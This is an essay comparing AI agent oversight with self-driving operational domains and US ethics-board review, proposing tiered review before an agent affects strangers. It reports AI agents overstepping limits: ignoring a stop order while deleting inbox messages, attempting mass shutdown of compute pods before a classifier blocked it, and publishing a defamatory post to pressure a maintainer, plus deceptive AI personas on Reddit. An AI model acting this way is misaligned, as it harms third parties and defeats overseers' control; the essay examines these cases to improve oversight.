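Driving is a single task, even though roads vary. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) accepts that nobody can list every driving situation, but expects tests to cover all the essential scenarios in the original design. A general-purpose agent has no fixed task on which to base such scenarios. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers build AI agents to be flexible, so nobody can list all their possible sequences of actions and failures. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which concerns camera-based aircraft landing, argues that engineers mostly use machine learning because they cannot specify the domain well.

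A Level 3 feature has to recognise that it is leaving its domain before it can ask the driver to take over. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains that a trained system covers its domain only approximately, and gives the example of a Chinese traffic sign shown to a detector made for Europe. The office agent has a harder problem, because some of the people who write to it want to deceive it. A false email announcing a supplier's new bank details looks like ordinary correspondence, so the agent may not recognise that paying the next invoice would take it outside its domain of known suppliers and that it should ask first.

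The bank can catch this by comparing the account number with a list of approved accounts, without having to judge whether the email is convincing. Wherever possible, the charity should use this kind of check to detect that the agent has left its domain.

### Stopping safely

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) applies the minimal risk condition to AI agents built on language models. When an agent leaves its domain or has a critical failure, the system brings it to a safe state planned in advance and then restricts the agent's plan or hands control to a person.

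Such a state can be hard to find. Suppose the office agent is moving donor records to a new database and deleting the old copies as it goes. If somebody stops it halfway, neither database is complete. If the agent stops after sending a payment but before recording it, it may pay the same invoice again when it restarts. Engineers can partly prevent these problems by grouping database changes into a transaction, which either completes in full or has no effect, and by giving each payment request a unique reference so that the bank ignores a repeat. Stopping safely therefore often means finishing the current step and starting nothing new. Before it gives the agent the task, the charity needs to decide where each step ends.

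Stopping other programs can be harmful too. In a long session at Anthropic, Claude Code tried to shut down processes on about 2,000 pods, which are groups of running programs, and queued deletions that would have ended AI training jobs on hundreds of chips. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

The charity also needs a way to stop the agent that does not depend on its cooperation. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an AI agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Cancelling the agent's login would stop it, but might interrupt a step halfway. That risk is clearly worth taking to stop deletions, but may not be worth taking when a payment is already on its way.

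Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action if its classifier blocks three in a row, or twenty in a session. If the user has gone home, the agent can usually wait until morning, whereas a car in traffic has only seconds to hand over control. Waiting can still do harm if the unread messages include one about a neighbour in difficulty, so the charity should decide how long the inbox can go unattended.

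### One supervisor and many agents

A driver supervises one car continuously, but people supervise AI agents in more ways. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found four among software developers: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it live and reviewing its work afterwards. Takeover times in cars are relevant only to live monitoring.

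Reviewing an agent's work afterwards lets people supervise in batches. Anthropic describes how Nuro, a self-driving technology company, runs research agents overnight and has engineers review the code changes in the morning. This works because a proposed code change has no effect until somebody accepts it. A morning review of the office agent's emails would come too late for any message it had already sent.

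Batches also grow quickly. Ten office agents would take 2,000 actions a day. One supervisor would need almost four and a half hours to approve them all at eight seconds each, the pace of people in Yan's study, who approved many actions they should have refused. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 58% of developers found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents. Only 20% said they logged or audited what their agents did, although a supervisor who was not watching has few other ways to find out.

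### Who sets the permission

A carmaker decides the level of a driving feature, and the driver cannot turn Level 2 into Level 4 by changing a setting. The organisation that deploys an AI agent often makes this decision, and sometimes the user does. Administrators can set Claude Code's default mode for a whole organisation or turn off its automatic mode. Garner Health, an Anthropic customer, made automatic mode the default for all 550 employees. Cihon and colleagues note that developers who build on AutoGen ultimately decide how their applications involve people.

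The maker's description of an agent is therefore a poor guide to how closely anyone will supervise it. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the most autonomy an agent may have with particular tools in particular surroundings. Changing the tools or the surroundings could invalidate the certificate. A certificate for the office agent as sold would probably lapse when the charity connected its bank account. The charity has to make its own decision about supervision, record who made it, and lock the settings so that a busy employee cannot switch off the prompts.

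### An agent with named tools and tasks

A defender of the analogy can reply that the office agent does have a domain, because the charity has limited it to named tools and tasks. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes extending operational design domains to AI systems in general and specifying, among other things, the application and the people involved.

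*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes an example of this, a scientific computing platform whose AI agents may by default edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking. They need the user's confirmation to write anywhere else in the user's home folder or to submit a workflow. One reason for limiting where they can write is that an agent with free access to its own configuration file could change its permissions. Ordinary software can enforce this limit because a file is either in one of the permitted folders or not.

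The reply is convincing for payments, where the charity can specify the suppliers, the amounts and the daily total. It is weaker for email, because a list of permitted addresses does not limit what the agent writes to them. It fails almost completely for a tool that can run any command on a computer, because restricting the agent to that tool rules out hardly anything. A tighter domain also reduces the range of tasks the agent can do, which is a real drawback if the charity bought it to deal with whatever arrives in the inbox.

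A list of permitted tools also differs from a car's domain, which describes the conditions in which the maker designed the feature to work. The charity may allow the agent to answer messages in Portuguese without knowing whether it answers them well. The charity should keep a second list, of the tasks and conditions in which the agent has succeeded in trials, and let the agent work unsupervised only when both lists cover the work.

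## How a study is sorted into exempt, expedited or full review

In the United States, ethics review follows the Common Rule, the main part of the federal regulations on research involving people. It is called "common" because many agencies have adopted it. A study is sorted by asking four questions in order: whether the project is research, whether it involves human subjects, whether it is exempt, and whether it qualifies for expedited review. Research on people that is neither exempt nor eligible for expedited review goes to the full institutional review board (IRB).

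### Research and human subjects

The Code of Federal Regulations defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A hospital that surveys its patients only to improve its own menu is probably not doing research. The same survey would be research if the hospital designed it to learn how illness affects appetite. Whether a study counts as research therefore depends on its purpose, much as a driving-automation level depends on what the manufacturer intends. The definition excludes journalism, biography, public health surveillance and criminal investigations.

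A human subject is a living person whom a researcher learns about by interacting with them, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. Someone who reads the named files of living patients therefore has human subjects, even without meeting them, but a historian who reads the files of dead patients does not. The information must also be about the person, so a manager who only tells a researcher how many machines a factory owns is not a human subject.

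### Exempt research

The regulations exempt eight kinds of research, including studies of ordinary teaching methods, taste tests of food, and surveys and interviews with adults. An interview study has to meet one of three conditions:

- The researcher's records do not readily identify anyone.
- Disclosure of the answers could not reasonably expose people to legal action or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation.
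- The records do identify people, but the IRB has checked that the privacy protections are adequate. This is called limited IRB review, and one member can do it.

Some mild experiments on consenting adults are exempt on the same three conditions. The experiments must be brief, harmless and painless, and the researcher must have no reason to expect that anyone will find them offensive or embarrassing. Examples include playing an online game, solving puzzles in a noisy room and dividing a small sum of money with a stranger. If the researcher deceives participants about the study's purpose, the study is exempt only if the participants agree beforehand to be misled.

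Except where limited review is required, the regulations do not specify who decides that a study is exempt, so practice varies. The University of Iowa's IRB reviews exemption requests itself, according to the university's *Exemption Categories Tool* (2025). It also requires the research to be of no more than minimal risk, a condition not in the federal list of exemptions, and has chosen not to use two of the eight exemptions. A study could therefore be exempt at one university and need review at another.

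### Minimal risk

If a study is not exempt, the next step is to decide whether its risk is minimal. Under the federal definition, a study's risk is minimal if the harm or discomfort it may cause is no more likely and no more severe than what people normally face in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations or tests.

The "or" creates two baselines, and staying within either is enough. A study that asks office workers to take the stairs instead of the lift relies on the first. A blood draw relies on the second, because it is a normal part of a check-up but few people have one on an ordinary day.

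Because the probability and magnitude of harm both count, a remote chance of death does not automatically put a study above minimal risk. People accept such a chance whenever they get into a car. A near-certain harm can also count as minimal risk if it is slight, like the sting of a needle.

### Two tests for expedited review

Minimal risk is not enough for expedited review. Every procedure in the study must also appear on HHS's 1998 list. Among the listed procedures are:

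- blood draws from healthy adults who are not pregnant and weigh at least 110 pounds, up to 550 ml in eight weeks and no more than twice a week
- painless collection of saliva, hair or nail clippings
- magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), ultrasound and similar scans without sedation
- surveys, interviews and focus groups that are not already exempt, such as interviews with children

A study can meet one of the two conditions for expedited review but not the other. A single chest X-ray is a routine examination, and a board might well consider its risk minimal, but the list excludes X-rays, so the full board has to review the study. Drawing blood is on the list, but it could carry more than minimal risk for someone with a serious clotting disorder.

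Some research is excluded from expedited review, whatever procedure it uses. This includes all classified research. It also includes any study in which identifying the subjects or their answers could reasonably lead to prosecution, a lawsuit, stigma, or the loss of a job or insurance, unless the researcher's protections reduce the privacy risk to a minimal level.

Under the 2018 revision of the Common Rule, a study that uses only listed procedures now qualifies for expedited review unless the reviewer finds that it involves more than minimal risk. The IRB must keep a record of the reviewer's reasons for that finding. A federal advisory committee described the new rule as a presumption of minimal risk in recommendations to HHS in December 2017. HHS still posts the 1998 list, which warns against assuming that listed procedures involve minimal risk, but the revised regulation is binding and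 more recent, so the presumption should prevail.

The committee also proposed a new list that would have added skin samples up to 2 mm wide and radiation doses about equal to that of one chest X-ray. Under that list, the X-ray study above would no longer have needed review by the full board.

The reviewer is the IRB's chair or one or more experienced members whom the chair selects. They apply the same criteria as the full board, including the rules on consent, and can approve a study or require changes but cannot reject it. The regulations give no reason for this limit, but it prevents one person from blocking a colleague's research. A reviewer who thinks a study should not go ahead has to take it to the full board, which must give written reasons for a refusal and let the researcher respond.

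A full board has at least five members. At least one must have mainly nonscientific concerns, and at least one must have no other connection to the institution. Members with a conflict of interest cannot review the study. Most of the board must attend the meeting, and approval requires the votes of a majority of those present.

The arrangement gives less protection against the opposite mistake, since one person can approve a study that should have been refused. The IRB must keep all its members informed of expedited approvals, as NIH's draft biosafety policy would require for delegated ones, but members may learn of an approval too late to prevent harm. The safety of expedited review therefore depends heavily on sorting studies correctly.

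### One interview study in four versions

Suppose a researcher wants to interview 40 nurses with back pain and ask whether they have ever taken painkillers from the hospital's stock.

| Version | Review | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Written notes that identify nobody | Exempt | The study consists only of interviews with adults, and the notes are anonymous |
| Names kept for a second interview a year later | Exempt after limited IRB review | A leak could cost a nurse their job, so the IRB has to check the privacy protections |
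| Names kept securely, plus a saliva sample | Expedited | The study is no longer only interviews, but both procedures are listed and the risk is minimal |
| Names kept securely, plus an X-ray of the back | Full board | X-rays are not on the list |

If the researcher used X-rays that the nurses' own doctors had already taken, the last version could return to expedited review, because the list covers material collected for treatment.

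The saliva version could also need full board review, even without any new procedure. If the researcher planned to keep named recordings on an unprotected laptop, a theft could expose nurses to prosecution, and the study would fall under the exclusion for legal risk. But a reviewer would probably ask the researcher to encrypt the recordings first.

### How far boards agree

Boards disagree a great deal about what counts as minimal risk. The best-known evidence concerns children, for whom the rules are generally stricter than for adults (Institute of Medicine, *Ethical Conduct of Clinical Research Involving Children*, 2004). An IRB cannot approve a study that offers a child no direct benefit if the risk is more than "a minor increase over minimal risk".

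*How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards* (Shah, Whittle and colleagues, 2004) reported a telephone survey of 188 chairs of IRBs that reviewed research on children, with a response rate of 84%. The chairs rated procedures done on healthy 11-year-olds purely for research.

| Procedure | Minimal risk | Minor increase | More than a minor increase |
|---|---|---|---|
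| One 10 ml blood draw | 81% | 17% | 1% |
| MRI without sedation | 48% | 35% | 9% |
| Confidential survey of sexual activity | 44% | 29% | 19% |
| Allergy skin test | 23% | 43% | 27% |
| Weekly 10 ml blood draws for six months | 15% | 51% | 32% |
| Drug study with a 1 in 100,000 chance of death | 7% | 30% | 59% |

The remaining chairs did not know or gave no rating. A single blood draw was the only procedure that most chairs considered minimal-risk. The allergy test is a routine examination, one of the two baselines in the definition, but 70% of chairs rated it above minimal risk. Fewer than half rated an MRI scan minimal-risk, although MRI had been on the expedited list since 1998.

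These ratings were quick answers that individual board chairs gave in 2002 about hypothetical studies. The interviewers did not give them the definition of minimal risk before asking for the ratings. A real board would have had a full protocol and a discussion, which might have resolved some of the disagreement.

Real decisions can vary just as much, though. In *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (2006), Lee Green and colleagues describe submitting one observational study for review at 43 clinics in a single health system, the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They had designed the study to qualify for expedited review. Ten sites gave it expedited review, 31 required the full board, one declared it exempt, and one rejected it as too risky. The approvals took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months.

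Some of this variation is deliberate. *Overcoming burdens in the regulation of clinical research in children* (2011), the proceedings of a consensus conference, says that the regulations leave each IRB to decide how much risk is acceptable. It argues that this makes it harder for hospitals to take part in joint studies of children.

Since January 2020, US institutions that collaborate on a study under the Common Rule have generally had to rely on a single IRB, so ten hospitals could no longer reach contradictory decisions on the nurses' study. But different boards may still treat two similar studies differently, and the choice of board now matters more.

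The government may also take more studies away from the boards. HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* includes a possible revision of the Common Rule that would expand the exemptions for some low-risk research and make it easier to approve trivial changes to a study. APLU's *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026), from an association of public universities, lists the plan at the proposed-rule stage. According to the Israeli science site Hayadan (2026), HHS acknowledges that some studies would receive less oversight and that institutions might apply the changes differently. Boards would have fewer studies to disagree about, but the decision that a study is exempt would matter more.

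### Putting numbers on daily life

Shah and colleagues thought many chairs were mistaken as well as divided. They estimated a child's risk of death on a rush-hour car trip across town at about 1 in 100,000, the same as in the hypothetical drug study. Most chairs had therefore judged an ordinary risk of daily life too high for an IRB to approve.

A later estimate weakens this criticism considerably. Medical Xpress (2011) reports six deaths per 100 million car trips among children aged 14 and under, and 40 per 100 million among those aged 15 to 19. At the lower rate, an 11-year-old would have to take about 170 trips to face the same risk of death as in the drug study. An average trip may be safer than one in rush hour, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. The chairs who thought the drug study far riskier than a car trip may well have been right. But many children take 170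 trips within a few months, so the comparison also depends on whether "daily life" means one trip, one day or one year.

The comparison came from a study of MRI that put the risk of death from a scan at four in 100 million, slightly below that of a car trip. About 12% of the 10- to 18-year-olds in earlier studies found the confined space disturbing, and 1.2% could not finish the scan because of claustrophobia. *Pediatric Magnetic Resonance Research and the Minimal-Risk Standard* concludes that the scan itself meets the standard but that sedation and injected contrast agents exceed it. If that is correct, the 44% of chairs who rated an unsedated scan above minimal risk were too cautious.

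In 2010, Rid, Emanuel and Wendler, in *Evaluating the Risks of Clinical Research*, proposed a method to replace such case-by-case intuition. They argue that people tend to underestimate familiar risks and that intuitive ratings give outsiders no way to see how a board reached its decision. Their method has four steps:

1. List the harms that the procedure could cause.
2. Place each harm on a seven-level scale. A bruise is negligible, a simple fracture is moderate, the loss of a finger is major, and death is catastrophic.
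3. Estimate how likely each harm is.
4. Compare each likelihood with that of equally serious harms in an accepted activity, such as driving or sport.

If the likelihoods of harm are comparable at every level of severity, the research is no riskier than the activity. Because each level is compared separately, a low rate of bruises cannot offset a higher chance of death. Rid and colleagues propose that regional or national committees make this comparison once for each procedure, and that local boards then check only whether the result fits their circumstances. This could remove much of the disagreement over allergy tests, since thousands of boards would no longer have to judge them from scratch.

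The method still requires judgement. Rid and colleagues ask whether a 25 in 100,000 chance of a broken bone should count as equivalent to a 20 in 100,000 chance. Their scale also gives no examples of social or economic harm, because its severity depends so much on context. The scale would therefore help little with the nurses' interviews, where the main danger is losing a job.

### Whose daily life

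Daily life is much more dangerous for some people than for others. *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks* (2006) points out that a daily-life standard would seem to let researchers expose children in a war zone to enormous risks for other people's benefit. South Africa's Medical Research Council avoids this by referring to daily life in "a stable society". The US commission whose recommendations led to the federal definition specified healthy children, but the current definition doesn't mention a group. Rid and colleagues note that many people, including the Institute of Medicine, take it to mean the daily life of an average healthy person.

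Some reviewers may judge risk against the subject's own life instead. In the survey of chairs, 11 (6%) rated a spinal tap without sedation as minimal-risk for sick children who had already had many, compared with four (2%) for healthy children. A child who knows the procedure may be less frightened, but illness should not be a reason to impose more risk.

*A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life* (2017) supports the standard but accepts that its defenders must also explain why everyday risks should set the limit. People run many risks because they have to or because they get something in return, and neither reason applies to a child in a study that offers no benefit. Rid and colleagues partly avoid this problem by choosing activities that seem acceptable even when the person gains nothing, such as driving to a charity event or playing in a charity basketball game. This would exclude a commute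 through a dangerous neighbourhood.

Although the limit is fixed at the risks of a healthy person's daily life, the 2017 advisory committee told reviewers to consider subjects' age, health, and social and economic circumstances when they estimate the harm. An interview about domestic violence, for example, could be far more dangerous for someone who still lives with a violent partner than for someone who left years ago, so it might fall below the limit only for the second person.

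## Deciding how much review an AI agent needs before it affects strangers

An organisation can sort the uses of an AI agent much as an ethics board sorts studies. Some uses need no review, one trained person can clear others, and a committee reviews the rest. This happens once, before a use begins, so people or software must still check individual actions. The review mainly protects third parties, who otherwise have no say in what the organisation allows.

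### Three routes

The lists below are an illustration for a small office, not a published standard.

| Route | Uses | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| No review | Finding information for staff; drafting text that a colleague sends under their own name; editing files that do not affect outsiders | The manager, who records the use |
| One trained reviewer | Fixed receipts; answers to routine questions from people who wrote first; payments to suppliers who know that an AI agent handles them | Someone whose own work does not depend on the agent |
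| Committee | Everything else, including first contact with strangers, public posts about named people, and guessing personal traits from someone's messages | At least three people, one of them from outside the organisation |

The single reviewer can clear a use only if it is on the list and poses a low risk to third parties, meaning roughly no more than the risks of daily life. Each condition excludes some uses that the other would allow. Answers to routine questions are on the list, but a charity that helps people leave violent homes could endanger someone by replying to an email address that a partner can read. A birthday greeting on a volunteer's public page is probably harmless, but public posts are not on the list, so the committee would review the first such greeting and could then add them to the list.

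The rule that an expedited reviewer cannot reject a study seems worth dropping. If the charity's reviewer refuses a use, staff can still write the emails, so a wrong refusal does little harm. The reviewer should be able to refuse, and the manager could appeal to the committee.

The office agent needs all three routes. It can find information without review as long as the results go only to colleagues who could already open the files. It can also edit most files without review. The committee should review edits to the list of households that receive food parcels, because an error there could leave a family without food even though the agent never contacts them. The reviewer can approve payments once the charity has told its suppliers about the agent, since spending caps already limit the charity's own loss.

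The reviewer can also clear answers about opening hours. If a message concerns a neighbour in difficulty, the agent should pass it to a person. An appeal to 500 local businesses would need the committee's approval, because none of them wrote first. The mail program should enforce these rules by sending only replies to people who have written in, unless the committee has approved other messages.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

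Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI-powered accounts to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to change it. According to the researchers' summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the accounts commented on 1,061 posts. In one group, a second AI model read the author's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics to make the reply more persuasive. Users credited 18% of these personalised comments with changing a view, compared with about 3% of comments by people. Comments written without the personal details did almost as well, at 17%. The results exclude 583 posts that users later deleted, although the experiment had reached their authors too.

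The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers did not ask its moderators beforehand. The CMV Mod Team (2025), in *META*, told users that the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. A researcher had checked every comment for harm before it appeared, but this did not prevent the problem, probably because the researcher had already accepted the study's methods. An agent's first contact with strangers should therefore go to the committee, even if a person will approve every message.

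The researchers wrote that the ethics committee that reviewed their study had approved it, but the university gave a less favourable account in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university said the committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and given non-binding advice to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. According to the moderators, the researchers also switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again. In one prompt, the researchers falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent.

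In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst explains what she would have checked:

- whether the risks were like those of daily life
- whether another method could answer the question
- whether the knowledge was worth going without consent
- whether the researchers would tell participants afterwards and let them withdraw their data

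Hurst would also have required the moderators' permission, just as a researcher needs a school's permission to study its pupils. She thought the trauma-therapist persona probably ruled out a low-risk classification, but admitted she might not have foreseen that persona. A tiered rule could address this by making the applicant list every identity the agent may claim and requiring a new review for any other.

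The university told the moderators that the risks were minimal. Critics disagreed in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, said that manipulating people without consent was not low-risk and that the discussion on Reddit showed it had caused harm. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people. The critics seem right that the study was not low-risk, because people do not ordinarily receive invented stories of abuse from software that has profiled them. It is harder to say how much lasting harm the study did, because people's anger in a discussion does not measure that.

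The Zurich researchers argued that disclosing the AI would have made their study impossible. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum. That method deceives nobody, but it cannot show how the forum's members would respond in a live argument. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) used a method closer to the Zurich one. Its participants consented at the start, knowing that they might see persuasive material, and a monitoring system immediately alerted its researchers to unsafe exchanges. Yale and Columbia deemed the study exempt. This method is an imperfect substitute because people who know they are in a study may behave differently. Still, a committee should have asked the Zurich researchers why they could not obtain similar consent.

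The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the researchers decided not to publish their results. The ethics committee said it would review studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand. Even after the experiment became public, a data-protection official told SWI swissinfo.ch that it was unclear whether the university or individual researchers had conducted it. An application to use an AI agent should therefore name the person responsible.

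### Unsolicited thank-you emails

On 25 December 2025, AI agents began emailing unsolicited thank-you notes to well-known programmers. The agents belonged to AI Village, a public project in which the non-profit Sage gives AI agents computers, a group chat and open-ended goals. Simon Willison, a programmer who investigated the emails, found that the agents' goal for the day was "Do random acts of kindness."

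One recipient, Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, was furious. It's FOSS's *F*** You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious* quotes AI Village's own summary, which describes complaints from two other programmers and hundreds of unsolicited emails. Gizmodo's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agents Unsolicited Act of Kindness* reports that Sage's director, Adam Binksmith, acknowledged that Pike had a bad experience but defended the project as a way to observe how AI agents pursue open-ended goals. That may well be worth observing, but having the agents email volunteers would have shown much the same thing.

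Sage appears to have set the goal without outside review. A reviewer who saw only the goal might have approved it anyway, since it sounds harmless and does not mention email. A tiered rule based on both the goal and whom the agents could reach with their tools would have sent the project to a committee, because they could reach anyone whose address they could find. The committee could have allowed it with a small change, such as limiting messages to people who had agreed to receive them. According to AI Village's summary, the agents started work on an opt-in system after the complaints.

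### An attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* says he was following a policy that requires human contribution. Willison (2026) recounts that the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice. In an account reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh describes the post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. Some news coverage then spread the harm by including quotations from Shambaugh that AI had made up.

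The agent's anonymous operator later called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator apologised and said that they had not ordered the post or read it before publication. That claim is hard to verify, but even if true, it would not change how much review the agent needed, because anyone who gives an AI agent a blog and leaves it unsupervised has in effect permitted it to post publicly about named people.

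The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the operator's own system. This protected the operator's files but not Shambaugh. Under a tiered rule, the level of review would have depended on whether the agent could publish anything about a named person and whether the projects it approached accepted work from AI agents. Matplotlib already had a policy on such work, and r/ChangeMyView had a rule against undisclosed AI comments. Reading these rules beforehand would have revealed a problem in both cases.

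The operator seems to have acted alone, and a hobbyist is unlikely to set up a review committee. The maker of the agent's software could instead block publication by default until the operator has read the post. Some operators would turn this off, but people who only want help with code would have little reason to.

### Proposals for a review committee

*Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) proposes local committees for AI research, modelled mainly on biosafety committees. Each would have at least seven members, including one from outside the institution. Classroom demonstrations on systems without a network connection would be exempt. For some low-risk work, researchers would only have to notify the committee, but they would need its approval for early tests of new consumer products. A federal committee would also review the riskiest projects, such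 as deploying a system without a reliable off-switch.

Jordan prefers the biosafety model partly because ethics boards have vague standards of risk and reach very different decisions. The proposal therefore sorts AI systems into four risk groups, mostly by how they affect people's abilities and decisions. Autocorrect, for example, is in group 2 because it may weaken people's writing. Defamation of a stranger fits awkwardly into this scale, so a permission scheme for AI agents would need to add harms to reputation, privacy and safety.

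There would also be too few committees to review every use of AI agents, which are now ordinary office products. Jordan counted 1,362 registered biosafety committees and 11,913 registered IRBs in September 2019. The lists of uses that can skip committee review therefore have to cover most everyday work.

Mollen (2024), in *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, argues that companies and public bodies should face the same kind of ethics rules as universities when they test technology on the public. Mollen considers four possible reasons for treating them differently and rejects three, because company trials can be just as risky as academic ones, take place in the same surroundings and have similar goals. The fourth reason, that company researchers have different professional duties, is harder to dismiss, and Mollen calls the argument on this point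 "somewhat inconclusive".

Unequal rules also encourage people to move the risky part of a study to wherever nobody reviews it. Facebook changed how many positive and negative posts some users saw, to test whether this affected the mood of their own posts. Researchers at Cornell University then worked with the data, and Cornell's review board decided that no review was necessary because the data already existed. Mollen points out that others could use such an arrangement to avoid review deliberately, but does not accuse the Cornell researchers of doing so. A charity could do the same by hiring a marketing firm whose AI agent emails strangers, so the charity's rules should also cover agents that contractors run for it.

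Mollen acknowledges having little evidence that ethics rules reduce harm, and that the argument for equal treatment could also support looser rules for universities. The Zurich case supports this caution, since an ethics committee identified the main problems and the study went ahead anyway. Review of an AI agent will achieve little unless the committee can withhold permission.

Some proposals for an "IRB for AI" are meant instead to protect the AI systems. In case these systems have interests, researchers might monitor them for signs of distress or let them refuse a small share of experiments. Such a board could approve an experiment in which the AI agent was treated well but sent strangers hundreds of unwanted emails. An organisation that adopts an "IRB for AI" should therefore specify whom the board is meant to protect.

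### People who are not research subjects

US ethics rules would not cover most of what the office agent does. Answering the charity's mail is not research, because it isn't meant to produce generalizable knowledge. Even in research, the people at risk are not always subjects. *Review of Third-Party Research Risk*, the report of a 2021 workshop held by the US Office for Human Research Protections, describes a study in which a professor wrote to 200 restaurants and falsely claimed that a customer had caught food poisoning. The professor wanted to learn how managers responded, but waiters and cooks could have lost their jobs. Daniel Nelson, who presented the case, listed it among studies that would not ordinarily count as human subjects research. Pike was in a similar position, since AI Village was observing its agents rather than him.

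The bioethicist Seema Shah told the workshop that the main US rules on human research mention third-party risk only for fetuses and breastfeeding infants. She saw no good moral reason to protect third parties less than research subjects who have not consented. Third parties may be more exposed, because people who don't know about a study cannot take precautions.

The speakers discussed three possible limits on the risk to third parties. The strictest, near-zero risk, came from a group that advised the National Institutes of Health in 2017 against going ahead with a plan to infect volunteers with Zika virus. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a specialist in research ethics, suggested minimal risk, the limit that US rules generally set for studies without consent. She also described a looser limit from negligence law, under which people may impose reasonable risks on others. Whether a risk is reasonable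 depends on the value of the activity, whether a safer alternative exists and whether people can protect themselves.

A near-zero limit on risk would rule out nearly all email by AI agents, since any message can go wrong. Minimal risk seems about right as the limit for uses that one reviewer may approve. The committee could apply the reasonableness test to riskier uses, because it has time to consider alternatives and an outside member to question the organisation's view of the benefits.

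Existing review boards may not be the right bodies to do this. At the workshop, the philosopher Daniel Hausman said that IRBs have the advantage of already existing, but are overburdened and would handle third-party risks inconsistently. Many of these risks also arise outside research. These are good reasons for the charity to set up its own small committee. The application form could include three questions proposed by the medical ethicist Jonathan Kimmelman: whether bystanders are at risk, whether there is already an effective way to manage that risk, and, if not, how the plan should change.

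### When nobody can ask for consent

The office agent cannot ask a stranger for permission to send an email without first sending one. It also cannot easily ask people who are mentioned in someone else's message. Research has a similar problem with family histories. Nelson noted that a study might become impossible if every relative had to consent.

The charity can still give people some of the control that consent would provide. It could state in the first line of each email that an AI agent wrote it, name a person to contact, and include a simple way to stop further emails. The committee should make this disclosure compulsory, because an agent's operator may have reasons to avoid it. In a comment on Schneier's post *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, what appears to be an AI agent complains that websites block openly declared bots just as they block undeclared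 ones, which encourages concealment.

Fernandez Lynch recommended consulting the community when individual consent is not feasible. People who live with a risk may notice dangers that outsiders miss. After Hurricane Katrina, for example, researchers learned through consultations about unsafe buildings and bomb threats before they entered homes. The charity could show sample emails to a few donors and people who use its services, and it should do so before it buys the software. James Lavery, who works on global health ethics, warned that consultation can change little once plans and budgets are final.

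Consultation works best where somebody can speak for the community, as moderators can for a forum. Five hundred unrelated businesses have no such representative. Hausman was sceptical for this reason, and the philosopher Jonathan Herington added that decisions on a community's behalf lack legitimacy without a clear political authority. Some members will also disagree with whatever the community decides. The charity should accept a refusal from a forum's moderators as final. In other cases consultation can improve the plan, but the committee should not treat the agreement of a few friendly donors as everyone's consent.

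### A moving baseline and slow effects

The risks of daily life are a poor limit on what AI agents may do if the agents keep changing those risks. Someone who receives fifty automated emails a day would hardly notice one more, so a reviewer could approve each new sender until the inbox became unusable. By sending more emails, organisations would gradually raise the limit on their own behaviour.

The charity could instead compare the agent with a fixed standard, such as a competent office where people write the letters. Reviewers would ask whether such an office would have contacted this person, how often and with what chance of error. When the standard becomes dated, the committee can update it openly. A change in what people expect may justify an update, for example, because people who expect automated replies are less likely to feel deceived by one.

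IRBs are also instructed not to consider the long-range effects of the knowledge that research produces, such as its influence on public policy. This prevents a board from blocking a study because it dislikes the likely conclusions. In the Zurich experiment, the rule would have excluded the risk that propagandists might copy the method. It would not have excluded the loss of trust on the forum, because the experiment itself could cause that, whatever anyone learned. But Shah noted that some people interpret the instruction as excluding all risks to third parties.

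An office agent produces little general knowledge, so a charity has no reason to copy this rule. Its committee should consider slow effects of the emails, such as donors who stop reading anything the charity sends, but it does not need to decide whether AI is good for society. Jordan similarly would have a committee assess the harm from specific projects but not the overall value of AI research.

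### How small risks add up

Suppose each action by the office agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone. The agent takes 200 actions a day, or 50,000 in a year of 250 working days, so the charity should expect about five harms a year, even though a reviewer could easily consider the risk of each action low. If the actions are independent, the chance of a year without any harm is less than 1%. If the errors have a common cause, such as a faulty email template, the average is still five a year, but the agent might harm fifty people in one day and then nobody for a decade.

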